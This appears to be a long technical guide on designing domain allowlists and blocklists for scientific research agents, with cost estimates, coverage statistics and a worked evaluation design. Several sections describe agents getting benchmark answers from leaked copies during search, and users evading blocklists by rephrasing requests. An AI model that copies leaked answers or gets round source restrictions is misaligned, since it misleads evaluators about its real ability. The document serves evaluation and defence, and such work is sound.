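A list for all of science would exceed the 100-entry limit of some search tools. *Streetlight Effect in Post-Publication Peer Review* (Maddi, Monneau and colleagues, 2023) counted publications by publisher in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. Of the 10,097 publishers, Elsevier alone accounted for 17.4% of publications, the three largest for 35.2%, the ten largest for 50.6%, and the 26 largest for 60.0%.

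Those figures allow a rough estimate of the top 100 publishers' combined share. It can be at most about 87%, because the 26th publisher had slightly under 0.4% of the total and nobody below it can have more. The 13th publisher's share was about twice the 26th's, and if shares keep halving each time the rank doubles, the top 100 would have about 73%. An allowlist with 100 entries would cover somewhat less, because many publishers use more than one host.

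How concentrated scientific publishing appears depends heavily on the index used to measure it. The common claim that five companies publish half of all research goes back to *The Oligopoly of Academic Publishers in the Digital Era* (Larivière, Haustein and Mongeon, 2015), which used Web of Science, a selective citation index. Van Bellen and colleagues compared Web of Science with Dimensions, which includes far more journals. In Web of Science, the share of the five largest publishers rose to 59% by 2021, and four publishers accounted for over half of recent papers. In Dimensions, the five largest had 44%, and the top 11 together accounted for half. Of the 82,126 journals in Dimensions that were active between 2019 and 2021, 70,550 did not belong to a major publisher.

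The number of publishers is also growing quickly. Crossref had 23,600 members in 164 countries at the end of 2025, with around 230 joining each month, according to its *Highlights of a very busy year*. It has since put the figure at 25,000. Members include research funders and libraries as well as publishers. Still, some allowlists have room for fewer organizations than join Crossref in a typical two weeks.

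A list for a single field is much more manageable than one for all fields, because most publishers publish nothing in that field. Biomedicine is also easier than history or law, because small publishers have gained ground in every discipline but most of all in the social sciences and humanities.

### Approving databases or papers instead of domains

Instead of approving web domains, an operator can connect the agent directly to scholarly databases through their APIs or have it work from a fixed collection of papers on the operator's own computers.

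| What the operator approves | How a new paper gets in | What usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Web domains | The host publishes it | Paywalls, redirects, unvetted pages on a vetted host |
| Database connections | The database adds it | Abstracts without full text, uneven gaps in the index |
| A fixed local collection | Somebody adds it | The collection goes out of date |

Some recent agents have database selection built in. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature agent that takes as input a research question, a choice of fast or deep search, and the databases it may use. It connects to arXiv (preprints), PubMed, Crossref, Semantic Scholar (a free index with citation links), Google Scholar, ClinicalTrials.gov and UniProt (protein data).

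These seven sources restrict an agent to very different degrees. Approving only UniProt confines it tightly. Google Scholar indexes such a wide range of material that approving it is close to approving the scholarly web, and van Bellen and colleagues note that it generally lacks the quality control that studies of publishing require.

Choosing databases limits where the agent finds papers, but not where it downloads them. In deep mode, Weidener and colleagues' agent downloads full PDFs from open-access sources and publishers, so an operator who cares where the text comes from needs a separate allowlist for downloads. The agent also keeps running when a database connection fails. This makes it more reliable, but a report may then rest on four databases when the user thinks it rests on seven, so the log should record which ones responded.

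A stricter design fetches everything from one service. *EMBL AI Librarian* uses a language model to turn a plain-language question into up to seven queries in Europe PMC's syntax, and a separate program rejects malformed queries. The system retrieves up to 50 records for each query, splits the available full texts into paragraphs, and returns the sentences that bear on the question. It uses only the abstract when a paper has no open full text, and it ignores figures and supplementary files. It records which query found each piece of evidence, so a reviewer can later see why the agent read it. The system maintains no index of its own, whereas OpenScholar, a comparable system, has a datastore that covers about 45 million papers and takes up roughly 744 gigabytes.

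The main risk with a database connection is that its gaps are hard to see. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) compared OpenAlex's counts of papers in leading journals with those of Scopus, a commercial citation index. The counts almost matched in chemistry, but OpenAlex's was 36.3% lower in haematology. By publisher, it was 26.8% lower for Optica Publishing Group and 8 to 9% lower for BMJ and the Institute of Physics. Some of the missing papers may be in OpenAlex without a record of the German institution, in which case a search by topic would still find them. An operator can check for gaps by looking up the sampled references in each candidate database and counting the matches.

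A fixed local collection gives the most control because somebody can screen every document before the agent reads any. *ScholarStack* (2026), from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, tested collections of this kind, with 900 papers in one experiment and about 1,750 full texts in each of three subject areas in another. If screening takes ten minutes a paper, an expert would need about 290 hours to screen the 1,750 papers for one subject area.

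ScholarStack also has an open-world mode, in which the agent uses the local papers to plan searches of the public web. The local collection doesn't limit the agent's sources in this mode, so an operator who wants a closed collection has to turn off web search.

### What journal selectors check

Operators can save time by relying on organizations that already vet journals. The US National Library of Medicine selects journals for MEDLINE, the selective core of PubMed, with advice from a committee of outside experts who review scientific quality and editorial practice. PubMed also includes papers from journals outside MEDLINE, for example when authors deposit them in PubMed Central, so a paper's PubMed record does not show that its journal passed this review.

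The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) checks whether a journal is fully open, has editors and peer review, and is clear about its fees and licences. Web of Science and Scopus apply technical and editorial criteria and also consider citations. Van Bellen and colleagues add that both indexes favour English.

Citation indexes exclude a much larger share of journals than of articles. Van Bellen and colleagues counted 19,445 journals active in Web of Science at some point between 1980 and 2021, about a fifth of the 94,248 in Dimensions. Yet Web of Science had close to 42 million articles to Dimensions' 55 million, because the journals it leaves out are mostly small. An allowlist based on a selective index would therefore keep most articles, but the ones it loses come disproportionately from particular countries and subjects.

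No selection process cleanly separates good journals from bad ones. Van Bellen and colleagues used a well-known blacklist to help remove several questionable publishers from their data, but they warned that bad practice is a matter of degree and that sorting individual journals into two classes is unrealistic. An allowlist still requires a decision to include or exclude each journal, and the record of reasons is most useful for borderline entries, where a later reviewer may well disagree.

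All these criteria concern quality, not hazard. Some journals screen manuscripts for dual-use risk, but indexing doesn't depend on this. An operator who copies the MEDLINE journal list therefore has sources vetted for reliability but doesn't know how much hazardous information they contain.

### Paywalls, licences and refused crawlers

An agent may lack the right or the means to read a host on its allowlist. Weidener and colleagues limited their agent to open-access literature because automated access to licensed content was too expensive. They cite estimates that 46 to 50% of new papers are openly available in some form. The share is above 80% in astronomy and tropical medicine, about 50 to 55% in biomedical research, and below 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. A chemical engineering agent could therefore be limited mostly to abstracts, even if its allowlist included every important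 publisher.

A university's existing subscriptions may not give an agent access to paywalled papers, because publishers typically recognize subscribers by their network address or login, and a fetch tool on an AI company's servers has neither. The university can run its own fetch tool on campus, but many subscription contracts restrict automated downloading or the use of articles with AI systems, so a librarian should read the terms first. Some publishers sell separate licences for text mining. For a few important papers, the simplest option is usually for a person with access to supply the files, if the licence permits it.

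An agent may also be unable to read free pages, because a site can disallow AI crawlers in its robots.txt file or block them at the server. Policies differ between publishers and can change without notice, so the only dependable check is to try about ten articles from each host with the tool that the agent will use. Blocked hosts should stay in the coverage calculation, marked as unreadable. Otherwise the calculation will overstate how many papers the agent can read.

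### The work of keeping a list

Nobody seems to have published measurements of the staff time needed to build these lists, so the hours here are rough estimates. Resolving 600 references at two minutes each takes 20 hours, or less with a good script. Checking 50 hosts at half an hour each takes another 25, and testing that the tools enforce every entry might take 5. The first build is about 50 hours of work for someone who knows the field, plus the licence negotiations, which could easily take longer than everything else.

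After that, most of the work is handling exceptions. When a user needs a paper from an unlisted host, someone has to decide whether to add the host, supply only that document, or refuse. Supplying the document is usually best for a single request because it admits nothing else from the host. If several people ask for the same host, it deserves a proper review. Ten requests a month at 20 minutes each would take a little over 3 hours, but users care more about how quickly they get an answer, and people who wait a week for a paper will start using a different agent with no list.

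Requests for new sources also miss some that are needed, because neither the agent nor the user sees which results the search tool dropped. Every few months, the operator can have someone run a few typical questions through an ordinary search engine and note which useful hosts are missing from the list.

A periodic review should also repeat part of the original sampling with new reviews, and check that the old entries still work. Publishers merge and move their journals, sometimes after takeovers like Wiley's purchase of Hindawi in 2021. If a small journal lets its domain name lapse, a stranger can buy the domain, which will still be on the allowlist. Crossref's link checks are a workable model. For each journal tested, Crossref checks 5% of the DOIs, up to 50, spread across the journal's issues. A journal with 400 articles would need 20 checks, which a script can do in about a minute.

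### Small publishers, other languages and new venues

Ranking hosts by how often reviews cite them favours publishers that already get plenty of attention, and the effect varies by country. Van Bellen and colleagues found that researchers in English-speaking countries and northwestern Europe rely heavily on the major publishers, while the rest of the world is relatively independent of them. Bartell (2025) reports in *Crossref members over the years* that half of Crossref's members are in Asia and 35% are universities or scholar-led organizations. The local journals this ranking leaves out could be the ones an agent needs to answer questions about disease outbreaks or farming in a particular country.

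An allowlist that selects publishers by frequency would almost never include the smallest ones. According to Crossref's *The GEM program*, its scheme to waive fees for members in lower-income countries had 628 members at the end of 2025. They had contributed about 334,000 works, or roughly 0.2% of all Crossref records. Approving only open-access journals does not necessarily help small publishers either. In 2020, *Open access publishers* found that four commercial companies owned 63% of the titles with the DOAJ Seal, a mark for journals that met extra standards of good practice.

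Shared platforms are the easiest remedy because one entry can cover many small journals. SciELO and Redalyc together have around 800,000 open-access articles from Latin America, and Journal.fi has about 50,000 from Finnish journals. SciELO uses separate domains for different countries, so it needs several entries, but far fewer than listing each journal separately would.

An allowlist of platforms misses journals that run on their own servers. More than 40,000 journals used the free publishing software Open Journal Systems in 2024, many of them on university websites. An operator who builds a custom fetch tool could approve these journals by rule instead of by name, for example by accepting any article whose journal is in DOAJ. DOAJ would then decide which journals the agent can use, and new journals would be left out at first, because DOAJ expects a journal to have published for more than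 a year or to have at least ten research articles before it applies.

Methods that rely on past citations tend to miss new venues, since a journal launched this year appears in almost no reviews. Preprint servers fill part of the gap because they carry new work from authors everywhere, though they check it much less than journals do. To find gaps in language coverage, the operator can include reviews written in Spanish, Chinese or any other language the field uses, and calculate coverage separately for references in each language. A list that covers 88% of references overall might cover 93% of the English ones but only 30% of the Spanish ones.

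## Building a blocklist for the open web

The builder of an allowlist can start from reference lists. Nobody publishes an equivalent record of hazardous pages, so the builder of a blocklist has to go looking for them and cannot be sure how many are left. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Define the content to keep out.
2. Find the hosts that carry it.
3. Decide for each host whether losing its useful material is acceptable.
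4. Enter the list in every tool that can reach the web.
5. Test it.
6. Revise it on a schedule, and whenever someone finds a page that got through.

### Defining the content and finding it

The definition should describe a kind of text rather than a topic, which would be too broad. A ban on "dangerous pathogens" would cover much of infectious-disease research, including the wastewater laboratory's own influenza papers. A narrower definition might cover working instructions for making or spreading a listed agent and leave out its biology, history, detection and treatment. Two specialists can check the wording by separately sorting the same 100 pages. If they disagree about 20 of them, they should rewrite the definition before anyone uses it.

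Someone with biosecurity training should search for sites to block, since both the queries and the results are sensitive. They can start with the agent's own logs, pages that a document filter has flagged, and host names that other organizations share in confidence. For each site, they should record only the host, the category of content and the date, and should not copy the text.

Two people who search independently can estimate how many hosts they both missed. Suppose one finds 40 hosts and the other finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second person found 30% of the first person's hosts, so their 30 hosts are probably about 30% of all hosts, which makes the total about 100. Together the two have found 58, so they have missed about 42. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. For websites the estimate will usually be too low, because both people tend to find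 the same prominent sites.

### Deciding host by host

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, gives a detailed example of these decisions, though the blocklist it prints was meant to protect a benchmark from leaked answers. The benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and some of them are on the web with their answers. An agent that finds them during a test can copy instead of reasoning, a problem known as search-time contamination. The System Card includes the full blocklist for this exam.

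The list has 27 patterns, of which 10 cover whole hosts, 2 are keywords, and 15 cover single pages. Anthropic blocked all of Hugging Face, a platform where people share datasets and models, but only two papers on arXiv. Each paper needed three patterns because arXiv has separate addresses for the abstract, the PDF and the web version. An exam-taking agent loses very little without Hugging Face, but an agent that does machine-learning research would lose one of its main sources.

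An operator with a sample of references, like the 600 that the wastewater laboratory collected for its allowlist, can estimate this loss. The decision to block is easy for a forum with four hazardous pages and none of the sampled references, but much harder for a preprint server with four hazardous papers and 30 of the references, because blocking it could remove up to 5% of coverage. For mixed hosts like the preprint server, the operator can block single pages or leave the host open and rely on a document filter.

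OpenAI's search filter and Anthropic's public fetch tool cannot block individual pages. An operator using the HLE list with either one would have to drop its 15 page patterns and two keywords, or build a custom fetch tool that checks full addresses.

Custom matching rules can also block too much. Anthropic converts each address to lower case, removes the slashes, and blocks the address if any pattern appears anywhere in it. One pattern is "hf.co", Hugging Face's short domain. It also matches "hf.com", so the list would block a heart-failure clinic at the invented address examplehf.com. The keyword "last-exam" would block a student's post about a last exam if its address contained that phrase. Anthropic avoided the problem for the company Scale AI by writing "://scale.com" and ".scale.com", neither of which matches upscale.com.

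These mistakes hardly matter in a benchmark, but they could make a research agent miss good sources without anyone noticing. Before adding a pattern, the operator can test it against the addresses in past logs to see what else it would block.

### How far a short list reaches

The value of a short list depends on how concentrated the unwanted pages are. As an illustration, suppose that they lie on 10,000 hosts, and that each host's number of unwanted pages is proportional to 1/rank. The second host then has half as many as the first, and the hundredth has one hundredth as many. Blocking the top 100 removes

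(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000) = 5.19/9.79 ≈ 53%

of the pages. The next 900 hosts raise this only to 76%, and reaching 90% takes about 3,760 entries, far more than the 100 that OpenAI's search tool accepts.

The result changes sharply if the pages are more or less concentrated:

| Pages per host in proportion to | Top 10 blocked | Top 100 blocked | Top 1,000 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
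| 1/√rank (more spread out) | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| 1/rank | 30% | 53% | 76% |
| 1/rank^1.5 (more concentrated) | 77% | 93% | 98% |

An operator will rarely know which row applies to a given kind of hazardous text, but can get a hint by comparing the results of the two independent searches. If they barely overlap, the pages are probably spread over too many hosts for a short list to help much.

These percentages overstate how often a blocklist keeps a document out of reach when copies exist on other hosts. If a document has three copies, and each independently has a 53% chance of being on a blocked host, the list blocks all three only 15% of the time (0.53³). With the more concentrated distribution, it blocks all three about 81% of the time. An operator who wants to block particular documents should therefore count how many have no reachable copy.

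### Blocking Hugging Face in benchmark tests

The best measurements of how well blocklists work come from tests for benchmark contamination, because the tester knows exactly which text the agent shouldn't find and can score its answers with and without the blocklist.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They flagged a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face URL containing the benchmark's name. The rate was 3.4% on HLE for all three agents, 1.0 to 1.2% on SimpleQA, and 1.9 to 4.2% on GPQA. The paper summarizes these rates as approximately 3%, which fits HLE best, but pooling all nine combinations of agent and benchmark gives 2.1%.

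The team then blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the block lowered the overall HLE score by only about half a point, because it affected so few questions. That is still enough to matter on a benchmark where leading models are often a point or two apart.

Comparing results on the same questions matters because the contaminated questions could have been easier. The agents did no better on contaminated GPQA questions than on the rest. The effect on Perplexity's Deep Research agent appeared only when the team blocked the site.

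Blocking one site did not end the problem, although Han and colleagues did not count the leaks that remained, and their evidence for them is indirect. When they restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, perhaps because later copies and commentary had been helping the agents. But some of that drop must come from losing Hugging Face, and some later pages may have been legitimate sources. Date filters also leak. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues found major leaks for 71% of questions with Google's filter and 81% with DuckDuckGo's.

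Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran ordinary web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. For 13.8% of them, the extracts from the top five results included both a substantial part of the question and the correct answer. The method is rough, since a short answer can appear in an extract by chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, report that medical exam questions circulate on exam-preparation sites, forums, repositories and social platforms. Any list of addresses will miss some of these places.

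The leaks that Han and colleagues found also show how copies bypass controls on the original datasets. The owners of HLE and GPQA had restricted access to their datasets on Hugging Face, but other users uploaded open copies. Some of those users had also removed the canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find a benchmark and exclude it from training data. Han and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including source filters, searches for exact question text in retrieved pages, and human or automated review of the agent's steps. They also asked for several HLE copies to be removed or restricted, which protects every agent.

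A site that one search tool returns often may rarely appear in another's results. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with those companies' own search tools, and the agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspected that the tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Blocking Hugging Face would have made almost no difference to those agents in May and June 2025, when the tests were run. An operator limited to 100 blocklist entries should rank hosts by how often the agent's own search tool returns them, and rank them again after changing tools.

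### Rescoring Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic revised its blocklist for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web browsing, after publishing a score of 86.81% for a multi-agent configuration of Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, an improved check flagged 11 questions that the agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic updated the blocklist and reran those questions with the leaks removed. The agents still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and the overall score fell to 86.57%.

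The score fell by 0.24 points after Anthropic reran the 11 flagged questions. It would have fallen by 0.87 points if Anthropic had marked them all wrong. For the single-agent configuration, Anthropic marked the three flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 multi-agent answers. Only five were still correct after the update, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

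An agent that answers correctly after the block may have used legitimate pages, but it may also have remembered the answer from training or found another leak that nobody had listed. Memory is a serious possibility. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a test similar to BrowseComp but built from facts less than 90 days old. Models scored about 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, although human testers found the two about equally hard.

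The 8 answers that survived the block are reassuring in a benchmark, because the agents could probably solve those questions without the leaks. If the questions had asked for hazardous information, the block would have failed on 8 of 11. An operator testing a hazard blocklist should therefore check both whether the agent opened a blocked page and whether it can still produce the information. Specialists have to run that test under controlled conditions, and they should include a run without web access to find out what the model already knows.

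Benchmark tests are also easier than the real task in other ways. A program can search for the known wording of a leaked question, but hazardous instructions can appear in any words and any language. Malicious users, unlike people running a benchmark, may try to get past the list by rephrasing requests or supplying addresses by hand. A single missed document could give such a user everything they need, whereas a missed leak changes a BrowseComp score by less than 0.1 points.

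### What Anthropic discloses about hazardous sites

Anthropic publishes more about its benchmark blocklists than about any blocking of hazardous sites. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has appendices with blocklists for HLE and BrowseComp. The card's summary of protections against chemical and biological misuse lists real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempt from them, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and security against model theft. The summary does not mention a list of blocked websites.

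Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again includes the HLE blocklist in an appendix. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 blocks certain high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks for general users, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those limits for vetted users. These safeguards depend on the task and the user, and the card's summary does not mention the websites the agent reads.

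Anthropic may still block some hazardous sites. A developer has good reason to keep such a list private, because publishing it would give readers a directory of hazardous material. But an operator who can't see the list can't judge how much it covers. A developer could safely disclose the criteria for inclusion, the number of entries, the date of the last review and the test results, and an operator buying a research agent should ask for these. Until the developer provides them, it is safest to assume that the list adds no protection.

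### When a blocklist is worth having

The best argument for a blocklist is that it leaves nearly all of the web available. In Han and colleagues' tests, web search roughly tripled the HLE score of Perplexity's Deep Research agent and more than doubled its SimpleQA score. Blocking Hugging Face reduced those gains only slightly, and some of the lost gains had come from leaked answers.

A first version is also fairly quick to build. As a rough estimate, two people might search for a day each, spend ten minutes on each of the 58 hosts they find, and take five hours to test the entries. The total is about 31 hours, compared with roughly 50 for the allowlist in the earlier example. The operator doesn't need licences or a list of everything the agent might want to read.

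Blocklists work best when harmful content is concentrated on a few sites with little useful science. If specialists know of five websites that exist mainly to share dangerous instructions, blocking them is clearly worthwhile, even if they are a small share of all such sites, as long as nobody mistakes the list for complete protection. The agent loses almost no useful material, and a user who asks an innocent question is less likely to receive hazardous text.

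The blocklist can also help with unreliable content. An operator who keeps finding the same fake journal in an agent's citations can block its host in a minute. Even a partial list is useful for this purpose, because each blocked source removes some errors.

### The work of keeping it current

A blocklist starts to go out of date immediately, because new domains, mirrors and web archives put the same material at unlisted addresses. If a list initially removes 53% of hazardous pages, and 3% of the pages it still covers move to unlisted hosts each month, it will remove only about 37% after a year. The 3% is an assumption, and a single popular mirror could reduce coverage by as much in a day.

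Operators also get less warning when a blocklist fails than when an allowlist does. If an allowlist excludes a paper that a user knows about, the user may complain. When an agent reads a hazardous page that the blocklist missed, everything appears to work normally, so the operator needs a way to check for missed pages.

For its HLE test, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flag possible leaks. People then checked the flagged cases and marked the confirmed ones as incorrect. Within two weeks of its first corrections to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported that a better check had found three cases that the first process had missed, which lowered the HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The BrowseComp corrections followed less than three weeks later.

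An operator can use a document filter in the same way. If an agent handles 1,000 research questions a month and reads 30 pages for each, and the filter flags 0.5% of the pages, someone has 150 pages to check each month. At three minutes a page, that takes 7.5 hours, compared with a little over 3 hours a month for requests to add sources to the allowlist. At these rates, the blocklist's total staff time would exceed the allowlist's within five months. Both figures leave out periodic reviews. An operator without a document filter has no flagged pages to check but will find far fewer misses.

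Each confirmed page requires the same decision as before about whether to block the host, block only the page, or leave the host open. Searching for other copies at the same time helps, because blocking one address does little if the agent can find the same text at another. Two people can repeat the independent searches every few months. If they keep finding many unlisted hosts, the harm is probably too spread out for a list of this size to cover.

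Old entries need review as well. A site may close, remove the hazardous pages or change owners, and its entry wastes one of the 100 places or blocks useful material. Giving every entry an expiry date, perhaps a year away, forces someone to recheck it. When an entry expires, the reviewer should open the site outside the agent and renew the block only if the hazardous material is still there. The block should stay in force until the review is finished.

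## Measuring the research capability that is lost

Coverage measures how many of the needed documents an agent can reach under a list, but not how many correct answers the agent loses. If the list excludes a document, the agent may still find the same fact in another one or recall it from training, and it might have missed the fact even with the whole web available. To measure the loss, an operator has to run the agent on the same questions with and without the list.

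No published study appears to have measured how an agent's score on ordinary scientific questions changes when only the domain list is changed. Han and colleagues came closest when they blocked Hugging Face, but they reran only the questions for which an agent had found a leaked copy of the benchmark. Several other studies compare a curated collection with web search, but each also differs from this experiment in some other way. An operator who wants a figure for a particular list will have to measure it.

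### Four settings for the same agent

The operator runs the same model on the same questions in four settings, with the same search engine and fetch tool wherever the agent can search.

| Setting | What the agent can read | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Only the question | What the model already knows |
| Allowlist | Approved sites | What the agent can do with approved sources |
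| Blocklist | Everything except blocked sites | How much the blocked sites contributed |
| Open web | Everything | The score without any list |

Changing the search engine between settings would spoil the comparison, because engines favour different sites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that engines built for these agents typically return fewer than 30 results per query, often from a few domains, and that different engines favour different domains. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared six AI search engines with two traditional ones on 55,936 questions. Of the domains that the AI engines returned, 37% were absent from the traditional engines' results.

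Even with one engine, the measured loss depends on how the search tool applies the allowlist. Some tools may search only the approved sites and return ten results from them. Others may search the whole web, take the top ten results and drop any that aren't approved. If seven are dropped, the agent has only three results, and the allowlist looks more harmful than it would with the first method. The operator should test the tool that the agent will use.

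The tool settings also have to enforce the list, because asking the model to prefer certain sites does very little. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Adding a list of trusted domains to the model's instructions raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12% to 21%. If an experiment relied on such instructions, both the restricted and unrestricted agents would mostly be using the open web.

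A few other precautions are cheap:

- Give every setting the same limit on steps. Requests that the list refuses use up some of those steps, but this is a real cost of the list, so they should count.
- Alternate between settings on the same days, since the web and the hosted tools change.
- If the test questions are public, block known copies of the answers in every setting. Otherwise search-time contamination will exaggerate the cost of the allowlist.
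- Hide the setting from whoever grades the answers, whether that is a person or a model.

### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose the wastewater laboratory writes 200 questions. The agent gets 40 right without search (20%), 128 under the allowlist (64%), 139 with the blocklist (69.5%) and 140 on the open web (70%). To compare the allowlist with the open web, the operator sorts the questions by their results in both settings:

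| | Right on the open web | Wrong on the open web |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under the allowlist** | 118 | 10 |
| **Wrong under the allowlist** | 22 | 50 |

The net loss is (22 − 10)/200, or 6 percentage points. Search raised the score by 50 points over what the model achieved from its own knowledge, so the allowlist removed 12% of that benefit.

Only the 32 questions with different results help to show whether the loss is real. If the list made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to land in either group, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 is

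p = 2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,10)] / 2³² ≈ 0.05,

where C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 32. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The 95% margin on the loss is about

±1.96 × √(22 + 10 − (22 − 10)²/200) / 200 = ±5.5 points,

so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to 11.5 points. Using the same questions in both settings helps a great deal. With a different set of 200 questions for each setting and the same two scores, the margin would be ±9.2 points.

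Two hundred questions are therefore enough to detect a large loss but too few to measure a small one. With this much disagreement between settings, the operator would need about 350 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 6 points, and about 1,400 for a loss of 3 points.

The agent got 10 questions right only under the allowlist. The list may have removed misleading pages, or the agent may have had better luck on that run. Li and Zhao (2026) show in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* that many individual answers can change even when the total stays the same. They ran an agent with different search policies on 540 questions that each ask for one particular paper. Two policies had the same accuracy, 24.6%, but each got 60 questions right that the other got wrong. Some of those differences probably came from chance.

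The operator can estimate the effect of chance by running the open-web setting twice. If each run correctly answers 10 questions that the other gets wrong, chance alone could explain the 10 questions gained under the allowlist. Running all four settings twice produces 1,600 answers. Grading them by hand at two minutes each would take about 53 hours, so most operators will want a model to grade them and a person to check a sample.

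With the blocklist, the agent scored only one question lower than with the open web, a difference too small to distinguish from zero on a 200-question test. The operator can get a better measurement by searching the open-web logs for blocked sites. If these sites appear in the results for six questions, the operator can rerun those six perhaps ten times each, with and without the blocklist. The blocklist is unlikely to affect the other 194 questions.

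### Working out why an answer was lost

When the agent gets a question right only on the open web, the allowlist may not be the cause of the difference. For each of the 22 such questions in the example, the operator can look up the document that supplied the answer and check what happened to it under the allowlist. If its host was not on the list, adding the host or supplying the document will probably help. If the host was approved but the search tool did not return the document, the problem is in the tool's index or ranking. The agent may also have seen the document in its results and not opened it, or opened it and still answered wrongly.

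The last two failures were much more common than missing documents in Li and Zhao's study. When the agent searched with short keyword queries, it got 407 of the 540 questions wrong. For 64 of those, the target paper never appeared in the search results. For 277, it appeared but the agent never tried to search inside it, and for the other 66 the agent tried and still answered wrongly. A longer list of sites would not have helped with 84% of the failures, because the right paper had already appeared in the results. Missing documents would probably cause a larger share of failures under a real allowlist, since Li and Zhao deliberately included the full text of the target papers in their search collection.

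The way an agent words its queries can matter as much as the list. The target paper appeared in the results for 38% of questions when Li and Zhao told the agent to search with the complete question, and for 88% with short keyword queries. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 24.6%, with 86 answers gained and 49 lost (p is about 0.002 by the test above). That gain of 6.85 points is slightly larger than the loss from the allowlist in the invented example. An operator might recover much of the loss from a list by improving the agent's queries. Measuring the loss from the list itself requires using the improved queries both with and without the list.

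Evaluations should also count wrong answers and refusals separately, because a scientist may act on a wrong answer but can look elsewhere after a refusal. Einarsson and colleagues had their system answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 approved articles and once from the open web. Experts flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they reviewed, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the approved articles far less often, and only for being out of date. But those articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and the system often declined to answer because they did not cover the question. Among answers that did address the question, most of the difference in quality between the two settings disappeared. The system was a public information service with an unusually old collection, so these rates will not carry over to a scientific agent, but the study shows that an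 agent restricted to a narrow list can still give sound answers while answering far fewer questions.

### Curated collections compared with web search

One of the closest published comparisons is in *EMBL AI Librarian*, the paper mentioned earlier on a Europe PMC search system. The researchers took 91 questions from LitQA2, a benchmark of difficult factual questions whose answers appear in a paper's body but not its abstract. They removed the multiple-choice options, so a GPT-5.4 agent had to find the answer or decline to give one.

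| Source of evidence | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Web search | 92.3% | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| Librarian, searching Europe PMC | 95.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |

The restricted agent scored 8.6 points higher, but it also had a different search system. Librarian writes several queries for each question, ranks the results and picks out the relevant sentences, and any of these steps, rather than the restriction to good sources, could have produced the gain. The researchers also kept only questions whose supporting paper is available in full in Europe PMC, so every answer was in the collection, which no operator can count on.

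The gain is also small, at about eight more correct answers. By the test above, it would be significant at the 5% level only if the agent got wrong no more than two of the questions it had answered correctly with web search.

Other results in the paper suggest that the search system explains much of the difference. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the literature supports or refutes 419 claims about interactions between biological molecules. Its agreement with experts rose from 0.75 to 0.80 when Librarian replaced a search of PubMed and Semantic Scholar. In another, the language model GLM-5 wrote literature summaries using either Librarian or a keyword search of the papers collected for OpenScholar. With Librarian, a combined score for citation accuracy and completeness rose from 67.0 to 73.8 in biomedicine and from 68.5 to 79.4 in neuroscience. Both experiments compared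 one scholarly source with another, so leaving the open web cannot explain the gains.

OpenScholar scored 34.1% on the 91 questions, but this is poor evidence about curated sources because its 8-billion-parameter model is much weaker than GPT-5.4. A fair test of restricting sources would keep web search but limit it to Europe PMC's host, or apply Librarian's ranking to pages from the whole web.

In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the agent constant and replaced its web search with a fixed collection of papers. They wrote 1,200 questions in four fields, with roughly 40,000 to 50,000 papers in each field's collection. Half of the questions describe one paper by details such as its venue, its figures and the references it shares with another paper. On these questions, the open-source agent DR Tulu found the right paper 42.0% of the time with web search, and between 38.7% and 81.2%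 of the time with the fixed collection, depending on how the search tool ranked papers and how many it returned.

The best result came from BM25, a decades-old method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. With ten results per search, it scored 81.2%, while ReasonIR, a newer method based on a language model, scored 49.3% on the same approved papers. Hu and colleagues attribute this 32-point gap largely to the agent writing its queries as strings of keywords, which suits BM25. Two teams could therefore test the same allowlist with different search tools and disagree about whether it helps or harms.

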